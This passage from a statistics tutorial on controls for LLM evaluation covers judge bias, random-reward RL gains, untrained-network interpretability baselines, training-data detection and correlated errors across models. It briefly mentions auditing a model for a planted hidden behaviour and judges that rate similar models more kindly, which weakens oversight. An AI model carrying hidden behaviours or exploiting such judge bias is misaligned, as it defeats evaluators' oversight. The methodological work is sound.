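It was above 50% for many questions, including some with the largest models tested (14 billion parameters). The persona explained almost nothing in the smallest models.

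An artefact share of 50% is less serious than it may sound, because the formula compares the sum of four irrelevant parts with one relevant part. If the persona explained 20% of the variation and each of the others 5%, the artefact share would be 50% even though the persona mattered four times as much as any other part. Choosing five more contrasting personas would lower the share by explaining more of the variation, while odder instructions would lower it only if the models ignored them. The study covers small models and used the probabilities of the answer options instead of written answers, so larger models or another way of measuring answers could give different shares. Still, a researcher who uses one prompt cannot tell which part of it produced the score.

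### A judge that finds differences between equal groups

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* tests judge models on 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters had already scored the essays, and the average scores for the four topics were between 3.06 and 3.15 out of 5, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.47).

Six judge models then scored the same essays, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* analyses the average of their scores in the usual way. The test for any difference between topics gave p = 0.00019, and three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly after a Holm correction. The judges had scored essays on being busy about 0.15 points too high and essays on distance learning about 0.06 points too low. With 860 essays, these small errors were enough to produce a significant result.

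The judges would have passed an ordinary quality check. On 30 essays per topic, their agreement with the raters was 0.66 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), which researchers conventionally call substantial. Higher agreement does not necessarily reduce false positives. In the paper's simulations of five-point ratings, they were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, and the rate returned to normal only above 0.99. This is probably because a more consistent judge adds less random noise, so any remaining bias stands out more.

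The remedy is to use the hand-marked essays to estimate the judges' error in each group. In its simplest form, the corrected average is

$$\text{judges' average on all essays} + \text{average of (human score} - \text{judges' score) on the hand-marked essays}$$

If the judges average 3.25 on a topic and score the 30 hand-marked essays 0.15 points higher than people do, the corrected average is 3.10. The correction widens the error bars, because 30 essays give only a rough estimate of the judges' error. It is valid only if the analyst chose the hand-marked essays at random and did not use them to adjust the judges.

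With this correction, the p-value for any difference between topics rose to 0.31. Across 300 random choices of hand-marked essays, the corrected test was significant in 15 (5.0%). The paper says a researcher without the correction would have been misled every time, but the uncorrected analysis uses the same 860 scores in every repeat, so this is one false result, not 300. The 5.0% is an approximate false-positive rate, because the raters' scores show only that the topics are close to equal.

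Much of the protection against false findings came from accounting for how little information the judges' scores added. The corrected analysis had about as much information as 47 human-marked essays per topic, although the judges had scored an average of 215. Using only the 30 human-marked essays would have produced a false finding just as rarely, in 3.7% of the repeats by the paper's stricter count, but would have been less likely to detect a real difference.

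### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

A control can also test an explanation for an improvement. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. If the model's score rises, the natural explanation is that it learned from the rewards for correct answers.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with rewards assigned at random, which carried no information about whether an answer was correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

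Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to the training algorithm, which limits how far one update can change the model's probabilities. They argue that this limit favours behaviour the model already shows often. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code without running it, and the share of its answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90% under random or otherwise uninformative rewards.

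Another explanation is that the model's training data already included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark whose problems were not in the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

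Contamination may not fully explain the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are, and its authors believe that their training problems were new to the model. Even so, the model could have seen the test problems before. The review also cites evidence of gains in models outside the Qwen family and concludes that the question is open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and training settings.

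The size of the original gain is also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise the starting scores in several papers of this kind, including this one. According to *Spurious Rewards*, a summary on the research blog of the chip company Graphcore, critics put the untrained score at 64.3%, not the reported 49.4%. If they are right, random rewards raised the score by 6.5 points instead of 21.4, and correct rewards raised it by 14.2 instead of 29.1. The gain from random rewards would then be a little under half of the gain from correct rewards, instead of about three-quarters. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but also concludes that the model's starting score was probably too low, because the format of the test prompt didn't suit it. Part of the gain may therefore come from the model learning to cope with that format.

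Random rewards remove information about which answers are right, but they leave everything else in place. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training an OLMo 2 model with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens, either alone or after an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Neither version contained a problem to solve, yet the outcomes differed sharply because the prompt itself supplied useful information.

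So a researcher who invents a new reward and sees this model gain 20 points on MATH-500 can't attribute the gain to that reward, because a random reward may do as well. But the control doesn't rule out that the model really became better at using skills it already had.

### Explanations of networks that never learned anything

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people and ran a standard analysis. The results showed apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing thousands of locations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to methods that explain what happens inside a neural network. The control is an untrained network with random weights, which can't have learned anything.

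The paper's example uses a randomised version of BERT, an early language model, and 300 sentences from film reviews. In each layer of the network, the researchers looked for patterns of activity that correlated with whether a review was positive or negative. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level without a correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers don't expect these to survive a correction, so this part of the example shows the same problem as the salmon study.

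They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activity in one layer to predict whether a review is positive. It did better than chance, and a correction would not help here because the probe's success can be real. A random network still responds differently to different words, so a probe can probably learn which responses go with words like "terrible". Its success does not show that the network itself computes whether a review is positive.

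A researcher should therefore compare the trained network with a random one, not with chance. If guessing scored 50% and a probe scored 70% on the random network and 85% on the trained one, training would account for at most 15 of the 35 points above chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a formal test of this kind removes some false discoveries about probes and makes many of the remaining effects much smaller.

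Instead of randomising the whole network, a researcher can randomise one part of it or use a version saved partway through training. These controls test narrower questions, such as whether the information was already present before a particular layer. None of them solves the deepest problem according to the paper, which is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same trained network equally well, and all of them could fit it better than they fit a random network.

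### Simulated data with a known answer

When no real case is certain to lack the effect, the analyst can simulate one that does. Van Rooyen (2026), in *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, did this for a test developed on human brains. The test concerns access, which is whether information such as a faint sound becomes available for a person to report and use. One theory predicts that this happens all at once, so that responses to a faint sound fall into two groups, heard and not heard. The alternative is that responses vary smoothly. The test fits a statistical model of each kind and compares how well they fit.

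For a language model, the stimulus is a text with a varying number of clues about an unnamed concept, and the response is measured from activity inside the model. The original smooth model assumes that every concept needs about the same number of clues. If some concepts need two clues and others need eight, then after five clues the easy concepts give high responses and the hard ones give low responses. The data then look like two groups, even though the response to each concept rises smoothly.

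van Rooyen simulated 12,000 datasets with smooth responses, using 12 different settings. The original statistical models, applied unchanged, wrongly found two groups in 989 of them, or 8%. Most of the errors came from one setting, where concepts differed the most and the test was wrong 651 times in 1,000. Across the other 11 settings the rate was about 3%. The overall figure therefore depends on which settings the researcher chose to simulate, and van Rooyen warns against treating it as a general false-positive rate.

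A version adapted to language models made no such errors in the 12,000 datasets and detected 599 of 600 datasets that had two groups, but the groups were easy to tell apart in all 600. The adapted version gave uncertainty intervals that were too narrow in six of the 12 smooth settings, and van Rooyen says it is not yet ready to support a firm conclusion.

The right answer is known in a simulation, but a simulation can only reveal the problems someone thought to simulate. This fault would not have appeared if every simulated concept had needed the same number of clues. Resampling real data is more realistic, but the right answer is then unknown. When van Rooyen resampled human brain recordings, another version of the test found two groups in 12 of 100 datasets, and there was no way to tell how many of those results were wrong. Simulations also cannot show that two groups of responses inside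 a language model have anything to do with consciousness.

### What makes a control valid?

A known-negative control must lack the claimed effect, and the analyst needs to specify exactly which effect that is. For example, investigators who search a model for a hidden behaviour might use as a control the same model before it was trained to have that behaviour. The control is a known negative for the planted behaviour, but it may have other unusual behaviours. If the analyst counts finding one of those as a false positive, a good method will look bad.

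Even a few mistakes of this sort can distort the result. In the invented sweep, suppose the test's true false-positive rate is 1%, but a tenth of the supposed known negatives really differ from the baseline by 6 points. The test detects 66% of those, so the measured false-positive rate would be about

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 66\% = 7.5\%$$

The analyst would distrust a test that was working properly.

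The control must also be as exposed to the artefact as the real comparison is, or the measured rate will be too low. Matching the length of the edits, as Yang and colleagues did, is one way to equalise exposure. Analysts can't match features they haven't thought of, so they should use controls from several sources and check whether the results agree.

Finally, the analyst must choose the control before seeing its results. Suppose a test has a true false-positive rate of 5% and the analyst runs three separate sets of 20 known negatives. Each set has a 36% chance of containing no significant results, and the chance that at least one of the three contains none is 74%. An analyst who reported only the best set could therefore usually claim to have found no false positives. Similarly, an analyst who tries several kinds of rewording and reports only the one that changed the fewest answers will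 make the effect of interest look larger than it is.

### Known non-members that are newer than the training data

A control can easily fail the test of equal exposure, as happens in detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. Such detection is used in copyright cases and when researchers suspect that a model was trained on a benchmark. A detector usually measures how probable the text is under the model, on the theory that models assign higher probability to text they were trained on. Setting the detector's threshold requires non-members, which are texts known to be absent from the training data.

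The easiest way to be certain that a model wasn't trained on a text is to use one written after the training data was collected. But recent texts mention new people and events, and a model may assign them lower probability just because they are new. A detector that compares older texts with these recent ones may then be measuring the age of the texts rather than whether the model was trained on them.

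Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, offer a method with a guarantee on the share of false identifications. It works as follows:

1. Score every candidate text and every known non-member by how surprising the model finds it.
2. Give each candidate an empirical p-value, which is the share of non-members that the model finds at least as unsurprising, counting the candidate itself.
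3. Estimate the share of candidates that were in the training data, $\hat\pi$.
4. Multiply each p-value by $1-\hat\pi$.
5. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the reduced p-values.

The estimate in the third step relies on the largest p-values. Non-members should have p-values spread evenly from 0 to 1, while training texts should have mostly small ones. Among 1,000 non-members, about 50 would have p-values above 0.95. If only 30 of 1,000 candidates have p-values that high, then probably about 60% of the candidates are non-members and 40% were in the training data. The method uses a more refined version of this calculation.

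In one test with a limit of 5%, an average of 4.9% of the texts that the method identified were false identifications, compared with 13.1% for a 2025 method by Hu and colleagues. The adjustment for $\hat\pi$ can also greatly increase the share of training texts detected. In another test, with a much looser limit of 50%, that share rose from 52% to 86%.

The guarantee applies when there are many candidates, and it assumes that the known non-members come from the same distribution as the non-members among the candidates. Liu and colleagues suggest using texts from after the training cutoff or private documents as known non-members. Either source could break that assumption if the candidates are older published works.

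Suppose a publisher submits 1,000 old texts, none of which were in the training data, and the known non-members are all recent. Suppose also that the model finds the old texts less surprising by one standard deviation because of their age. About 260 of them would have p-values below 0.05, instead of 50. Only about four would have p-values above 0.95, instead of 50, so the simple estimate above would conclude that 92% of the texts were in the training data. With the p-values reduced accordingly, a limit of 5% and a large set of known non-members, the procedure would wrongly identify about 850 of the texts as training data.

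A low false identification rate on a benchmark doesn't rule this out. If the researchers draw their known non-members from the benchmark's own non-members, the two groups match and the guarantee should hold. But if all the benchmark's non-members are newer than its training texts, the detector can tell non-members from training texts by age, and it will seem better at recognising training data than it is.

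The best choice of known non-members would be texts that the developer withheld at random before training. An outsider could use unpublished drafts from the same years and by the same authors as the candidate texts. It would also help to train a classifier on the texts alone, without any output from the language model, and see whether it can tell the known non-members from the candidates. If it can, the two groups differ in some way that doesn't depend on the language model, and the p-values are suspect.

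Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Contamination Detection for Reliable LLM Evaluation with Statistical Guarantees*, control the opposite error. They want to remove contaminated questions from a benchmark, so they define a false discovery as a contaminated question that their method keeps as clean. A researcher needs to know which guarantee a method offers, because a limit on false accusations doesn't limit how many contaminated questions remain. Testing a detector only on known non-members also can't show how often it misses contaminated questions.

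### Choosing a control

The table lists the main error that each control can expose and one that it can miss.

| Control | Exposes | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One model compared with itself | Underestimated random variation in answers | A judge that treats different models differently |
| Shuffled labels | Patterns due to chance | Artefacts linked to the real labels |
| Rewording of matched length | Sensitivity to any change in the text | Bias that changes no more answers than rewording does |
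| Groups that people rate as equal | A judge that favours one group | Errors that the human raters share |
| Random rewards | Gains that don't depend on correct feedback | The actual cause of the gain |
| Network with random weights | Patterns that don't depend on training | Rival explanations of the trained network |
| Simulated data | Wrong assumptions that the simulation includes | Problems that nobody simulated |
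| Known non-members | A detector that flags too many unseen texts | Differences in age or style from the candidates |

The judge is the most likely source of the 6-point difference in the invented sweep, so the analyst should test it on answers from both models that human reviewers have confirmed are clean. The reviewers should not know which model wrote each answer or how the judge marked it. With 200 clean answers from each model, the judge in the earlier example would wrongly flag about 25 from the newer model and 10 from the baseline. That difference has a p-value of about 0.007, so a fairly small control would probably reveal a problem with the judge.

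Clean answers can only show whether the judge reports the behaviour when it is absent. The same gap could arise if the judge missed the behaviour more often in the baseline's answers than in the newer model's. To check for that, the analyst needs a positive control, made up of answers from both models in which people have confirmed the behaviour.

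## How much does it add when several models show the same result?

If the models' errors are independent, an effect that appears in many models seems unlikely to be a false positive produced by chance, because the same chance error would have to occur in all of them. Testing more models then averages out the chance errors specific to each one, but it doesn't remove an artefact that the models share.

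Suppose the analyst of the invented sweep goes back to the behaviour with the 6-point result. Seven of the eight models show it more often than the baseline, although only one difference is significant. A sign test ignores the size of the differences and counts their directions. If there were no effect and the models were independent, each direction would be a coin toss, and the probability of seven or more positive differences out of eight would be

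$$\frac{8+1}{2^8} = 0.035$$

This is a one-sided p-value, and the two-sided one is 0.07. The analyst also looked at this behaviour because one model stood out, which means that model's result can't count as confirmation. Without it, six of the remaining seven models agree, and the one-sided p-value rises to 0.06. A larger problem is that the models' results, unlike coin tosses, are not independent.

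### The effective number of models

Suppose the errors of $n$ models all have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of errors has the same correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

The effective number of models is the number of independent models whose average would have the same variance:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, credit this formula to a 1965 book on survey sampling by Leslie Kish. With eight models and a correlation of 0.5, it gives $8/(1+7\times0.5)$, or about 1.8 effective models. Even two independent models that agree would give a one-sided sign-test p-value of 0.25, which is weak evidence. Adding more models barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/\rho$, which is two here.

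A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for the invented sweep, because the analyst subtracts the same baseline rate from the rates of all eight models. If the random errors of the nine models, including the baseline, are independent and equally large, the shared baseline alone makes every pair of differences correlate at 0.5. In the sign test, seven or more of the eight models exceed the baseline only if the baseline has the lowest or second-lowest rate of the nine. If all nine have the same true rate, the baseline is equally likely to hold any rank, so this happens with probability 2/9, or 22%. Across five unrelated behaviours, the chance that it happens at least once is 72%.

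The table gives the corresponding figures for other correlations, assuming normally distributed errors and no real effect.

| Correlation between models' errors | Effective number of models | Chance that seven or more of eight differences are positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4% |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 34% |

The formula assumes equal variances and one common correlation, and an average correlation can be misleading when a few models fail together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) created such a case in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, using five small models with two prompts each as ten judges. They altered the reference labels to concentrate the errors among judges with a strong position bias. The average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority was wrong more often.

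### Replicating an artefact

Suppose a 3-point artefact affects all eight models in the invented sweep, and their chance errors are independent with a standard error of 2 points. Seven or more of the differences would be positive about 90% of the time. The average difference would have a standard error of 0.7 points, so a 3-point artefact would be more than four standard errors from zero. Extra models, like extra items, only make the artefact look more convincing.

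Fortuna and Bertalanič found a shared error of this kind when they asked 15 open-weight models to estimate quantities that nobody can look up exactly. All 15 overestimated on average, so combining them did not reduce the bias. Independent biases would have shrunk to about a quarter of their size. Errors in single answers from different models correlated at 0.59. By the formula, 30 such answers contain as much information as 1.65 independent ones. The models were fairly small and did not use extended reasoning, so the figures may differ for stronger models.

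Using several judges is also a form of replication, but strong judges share many errors. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Across six frontier judges, the average error correlation was 0.42 for judges from different companies and 0.40 for judges from the same company.

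An analyst who treats every judge's vote as a separate observation can therefore find significance too easily. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 response pairs and analysed the ten small judges' votes both by pooling them and by counting each pair once. In one category of questions, 28% of the sets were significant only when they pooled the votes. In two other categories, at most 2% were.

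### How often do models make the same mistake?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied two public leaderboards that use multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose evenly among wrong answers |
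|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, with other features held fixed, sharing a developer raised this agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. On HELM, where many developers don't disclose the architecture, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two average models, compared with 5 points on Hugging Face. Picking models from different companies therefore gives limited protection, especially if they are all accurate.

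Some models that look separate are almost the same. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between a Google model and one from the company Writer, but found that the two gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

The analyst can't put these percentages directly into the formula for the effective number, because $\rho$ in the invented sweep is the correlation between errors in the models' measured differences from the baseline. The analyst could estimate $\rho$ by running all eight models on many known-negative behaviours, or simply count how often seven or more models differ from the baseline in the same direction on those behaviours.

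More recent studies also find shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

The pattern also appears outside multiple-choice tests. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three current models classified students' difficulties in mathematics tutoring dialogues. Their agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was 0.76 to 0.78, but their agreement with the human reference was only 0.52 to 0.60. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three models from different developers correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research,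 so the comparison is rough. Errors can also correlate without similar reasoning, because a surprising outcome makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction.

### Measuring similarity between models of different accuracy

Raw agreement makes accurate models look more alike than they are. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, compared with 50% for two models that are each right half the time. An older measure, error consistency, corrects for accuracy but counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

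Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA that fixes both problems:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, meaning the average probability that the two models give the same answer. The agreement expected from independent models on questions with $k$ options is

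$$c_{\text{exp}} = q_1q_2 + \frac{(1-q_1)(1-q_2)}{k-1}$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. Independent models would give the same answer 65% of the time. If these two do so 80% of the time, CAPA is 0.42, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than independence predicts and 1 is the maximum.

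Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes by this measure too. They also had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after adjustment for accuracy. In the invented sweep, a judge that resembles several of the newer models could shift all their scores at once, which would look like replication.

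### Shared bias, flawed questions or tempting wrong answers?

Models may also choose the same wrong answer because the question makes it tempting. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike, and CAPA does the same. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts 70% of all errors and the other two attract 15% each. If two models choose independently and both answer incorrectly, they would pick the same wrong option $0.7^2 + 2\times0.15^2$, or 53.5%, of the time. The 60% on HELM is much closer to this than to the expected 33%.

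When nearly all models give the same wrong answer, the question itself may be faulty. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 models in an early set of results had failed. On seven of them, 36 or 37 models chose the same answer, which the key marked wrong. In six of those seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers such cases exceptional, and the models agreed less completely on the other 153 questions. Testing on a second benchmark may not reveal the problem, because errors in one dataset often reappear in benchmarks built from it, according to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026).

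Checking the questions by hand can distinguish between the two explanations. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models gave the same wrong answer on six of 198 problems from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. The paper treats four of the six as real errors and traces each to a shared convention or rule of thumb, such as reporting a heat of formation per mole.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. Models that favour the same answer letter will share some wrong answers for that reason alone. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found such a preference in a set of 24 models. Ding therefore calculated how often the wrong answers would match if each model kept its own mix of letters but assigned them to questions at random.

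| Claude model | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% | 0.003 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% | 0.005 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% | 0.07 |

Letter preference alone is therefore unlikely to explain the first two results. But all three comparisons use the same GPT-4.1 answers, so they are not independent confirmations. The shuffling also does not rule out tempting wrong options or wrong answer keys as explanations, and Ding notes that some questions appear ambiguous or mislabelled.

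Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. Their statistical model gives each combination of question and answer option its own difficulty. This greatly reduced the excess correlation between models, and in some cases made it slightly negative.

This does not establish that the models are independent, because Jo and colleagues estimated question difficulty from the same models' answers. When they included only OpenAI models, their analysis attributed shared mistakes to hard questions, so the models appeared uncorrelated. The correlation reappeared as they added models from other developers. They also prove that a flexible enough account of the questions can explain away any correlation. They conclude that some of the shared behaviour in the Hugging Face data is real, because the models cluster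 by developer and model family, and differences in skill between subjects don't explain the clusters. They leave the question open for HELM.

Estimating difficulty from other models partly avoids the problem. Hossain and colleagues used their small judges to estimate how hard each response pair was, then adjusted the correlations between the six frontier judges for that difficulty. The average correlation stayed at 0.47 on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. But small judges can't identify pairs that mislead only strong models, so this adjustment may be incomplete.

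When questions have no answer options, tempting wrong options can't explain why models make the same errors. In the estimation study by Fortuna and Bertalanič, the models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69 after adjustment for a general tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answer keys changed the shared error by only about 5%, so wrong keys were not the main cause. But the study can't distinguish between the effects of knowledge the models learned from similar texts and those of other features of the questions.

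Each of the three explanations can push several models in the same direction at once, so they all affect the sign test in the invented sweep in the same way, but they call for different remedies. If most of the seven positive differences come from the same few items, the analyst should have people check those items and then recalculate the differences without any faulty ones. If the items are sound, the analyst needs models that make different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues got closer to this by adding five small judges to their six frontier judges, which raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8.

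## What does agreement on arbitrary items reveal?

Models can agree for reasons unrelated to an item's content, such as a shared tendency to pick the first option. An analyst can measure how often this happens by giving the models arbitrary items, which are questions or choices whose content could not justify one answer over another. The models' agreement on those items is a baseline for their agreement on real ones.

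### Building the baseline

Suppose one item in the invented sweep asks each model to choose between a cautious plan and a risky one. Seven of the eight newer models choose the cautious plan, and the analyst wants to report that models share a preference for caution. As a check, the analyst writes 20 arbitrary items, each offering two plans that are identical except for their made-up code names. These items match the real one in instructions, length, labels and answer format, and every model sees the options in the same order.

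If each model's answer were a coin toss, at least seven of the eight models would agree on an arbitrary item 7% of the time, counting agreement in either direction, as in the two-sided sign test in the previous section. The analyst would therefore expect this much agreement on 1.4 of the 20 items. If it happened on nine, something other than content would be making the models agree, because coin tosses would produce nine or more such items only about three times in a million.

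The agreement on the cautious plan then shows little. Treating the arbitrary items as known-negative controls gives the real item an empirical p-value of $(1+9)/(1+20)$, or 0.48. If none of the 20 had reached seven out of eight, the p-value would have been 0.048.

With several real items, the analyst can calculate the excess agreement by subtracting the models' agreement on matched arbitrary items from their agreement on the real ones. If at least seven models agree on 12 of 20 real items and nine of 20 arbitrary ones, the excess is 60% minus 45%, or 15 percentage points. Its standard error is about 16 points, so the excess could easily be due to chance. With 500 items of each kind, the standard error would be about 3 points. The items would have to be distinct choices, because rewordings of one choice add much less information.

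A difference in percentage points also has a ceiling. If the models agreed on 95% of the arbitrary items, the excess could never be more than 5 points. Dividing by the room left above the baseline avoids this:

$$\frac{\text{agreement on real items}-\text{agreement on arbitrary items}}{1-\text{agreement on arbitrary items}}$$

In the example this is $0.15/0.55$, or 0.27. The formula has the same form as CAPA, the similarity measure in the previous section, but uses a measured baseline instead of one calculated from the models' accuracy.

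### Do models pick the same random numbers?

A request for a random number is the best-studied arbitrary item. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, tested 18 lines of open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Most earlier studies had asked for a number many times and counted the answers. Ansari calculated the probability of each answer directly, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens and the probability that the model stops after them. Without the stopping probability, the result for "1" would include longer answers such as "17".

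The table shows the most likely answers of the instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow requests) for 33 combinations of model and prompt format. The last two columns, calculated from Ansari's counts, give the chance that two of these combinations share a top answer and what that chance would be if top answers were spread evenly.

| Range | Most common top answer | Combinations with that answer | Two share a top answer | If spread evenly |
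|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 3 | 30 of 33 | 83% | 20% |
| 1–10 | 7 | 28 of 33 | 72% | 10% |
| 1–20 | 14 | 12 of 33 | 21% | 5% |
| 1–30 | 17 | 14 of 33 | at least 17% | 3% |
| 1–100 | 42 | 13 of 33 | at least 18% | 1% |

At every range, agreement is far above what an even spread would give, but only the two shortest ranges have something close to a common favourite. A few of the matches come from one model run with two prompt formats, which inflates the last two percentages most. An analyst should give the arbitrary items as many options as the real ones have, because a baseline from two-option items would not suit a choice among ten.

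Instruction tuning makes these choices much narrower. In all 15 pairs that Ansari could compare, the tuned model's choices were further from an even spread than those of the base model, which had been trained only to continue text. For numbers from 1 to 30, the base version of Gemma 3 4B gave 17 a probability of 3.1%, slightly below an even share, and the tuned version gave it 99.96%. Tuning favoured different numbers in different models. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five, and in Qwen3-1.7B it dropped from 17.8% to 0.04% as the model switched almost entirely to 15.

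The tuned models more consistently avoid the same numbers. They almost never returned the lowest or highest number in the range, which base models returned 30–60% as often as an average number in between. In the range 1–100, tuned models also gave almost no probability to multiples of 10, while base models gave them about as much as a uniform distribution would.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the same narrowing in the larger GPT-4o. It chose 42 in 78% of 200 requests for a number from 1 to 100, and it chose 7 in 97% of requests for a number from 1 to 10. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls. For numbers from 1 to 100, models from five other families favoured 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1, so only one shared GPT-4o's favourite.

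Jang and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo 2, through its training. They asked for random answers in stated proportions, such as 70% one option and 30% the other, and measured how much of the probability fell on the wrong answers. The average was 24% for the base model and rose to 32%, 41% and 44% after three successive stages of tuning. Training a Qwen model further on text without instructions had no such effect, so the cause seems to be something about instruction tuning rather than additional training in general.

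Partial agreement also appears in more recent systems. In *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, Żatuchin (2026) asked six commercial systems for six different numbers from 1 to 49 and got about 200 usable answers from each. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.5 had the same most common set, which made up 38% of Gemini's answers and 22.5% of Grok's. If one answer were drawn at random from each of these two systems, both would be this set about 9% of the time. Two systems that chose uniformly at random would give matching sets only once in 14 million attempts. The systems differed on 42, which made up 7–8% of the numbers from three of them, well above an even share of 2%, but never appeared in GPT-5.6 Luna's 1,200 numbers.

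These figures are limited evidence about the models themselves. Żatuchin, who runs a company that measures how AI systems mention brands, did not check whether the providers were returning stored answers to repeated requests. That would also make the results less varied, though it would not obviously explain why two companies' systems gave the same set. Wording also had a large effect. Grok's most common set made up 8% of its answers to one prompt and 72% when the prompt mentioned a lottery. An arbitrary item that differs from the real one by a single suggestive word can therefore give the wrong baseline.

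Asking for several arbitrary choices in one conversation also changes the result. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Llama 3.1 base models with four tuned versions. The tuned versions consistently favoured 7 when asked for one number from 0 to 10, which was already the base models' most common answer. When asked for ten numbers in a row, they spread their answers much more evenly but avoided repeats. Their most common kind of sequence had none, which would happen by chance only 0.15% of the time. If the real items each get a fresh conversation, the arbitrary items should as well.

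A baseline from one group of models also does not carry over to another. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, made 75,600 requests to six models in seven languages. According to Ansari's summary, the most common answers between 1 and 100 were 37, 47 and 73, which do not include 42, the most common answer in Ansari's own data. The most common answers also depended on the language of the prompt.

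### When position decides a forced choice

A forced choice requires the model to name one option even if it has no preference. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show how position can then settle the answer. They asked 12 models to choose between investments with different expected returns and risks, answering with a single letter. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If option A comes first, the probability of choosing it over B is

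$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+g)}}$$

where $g$ is the gap in logits due to the investments themselves and $\alpha$ is the advantage of coming first. (This assumes the model samples at its standard setting.)

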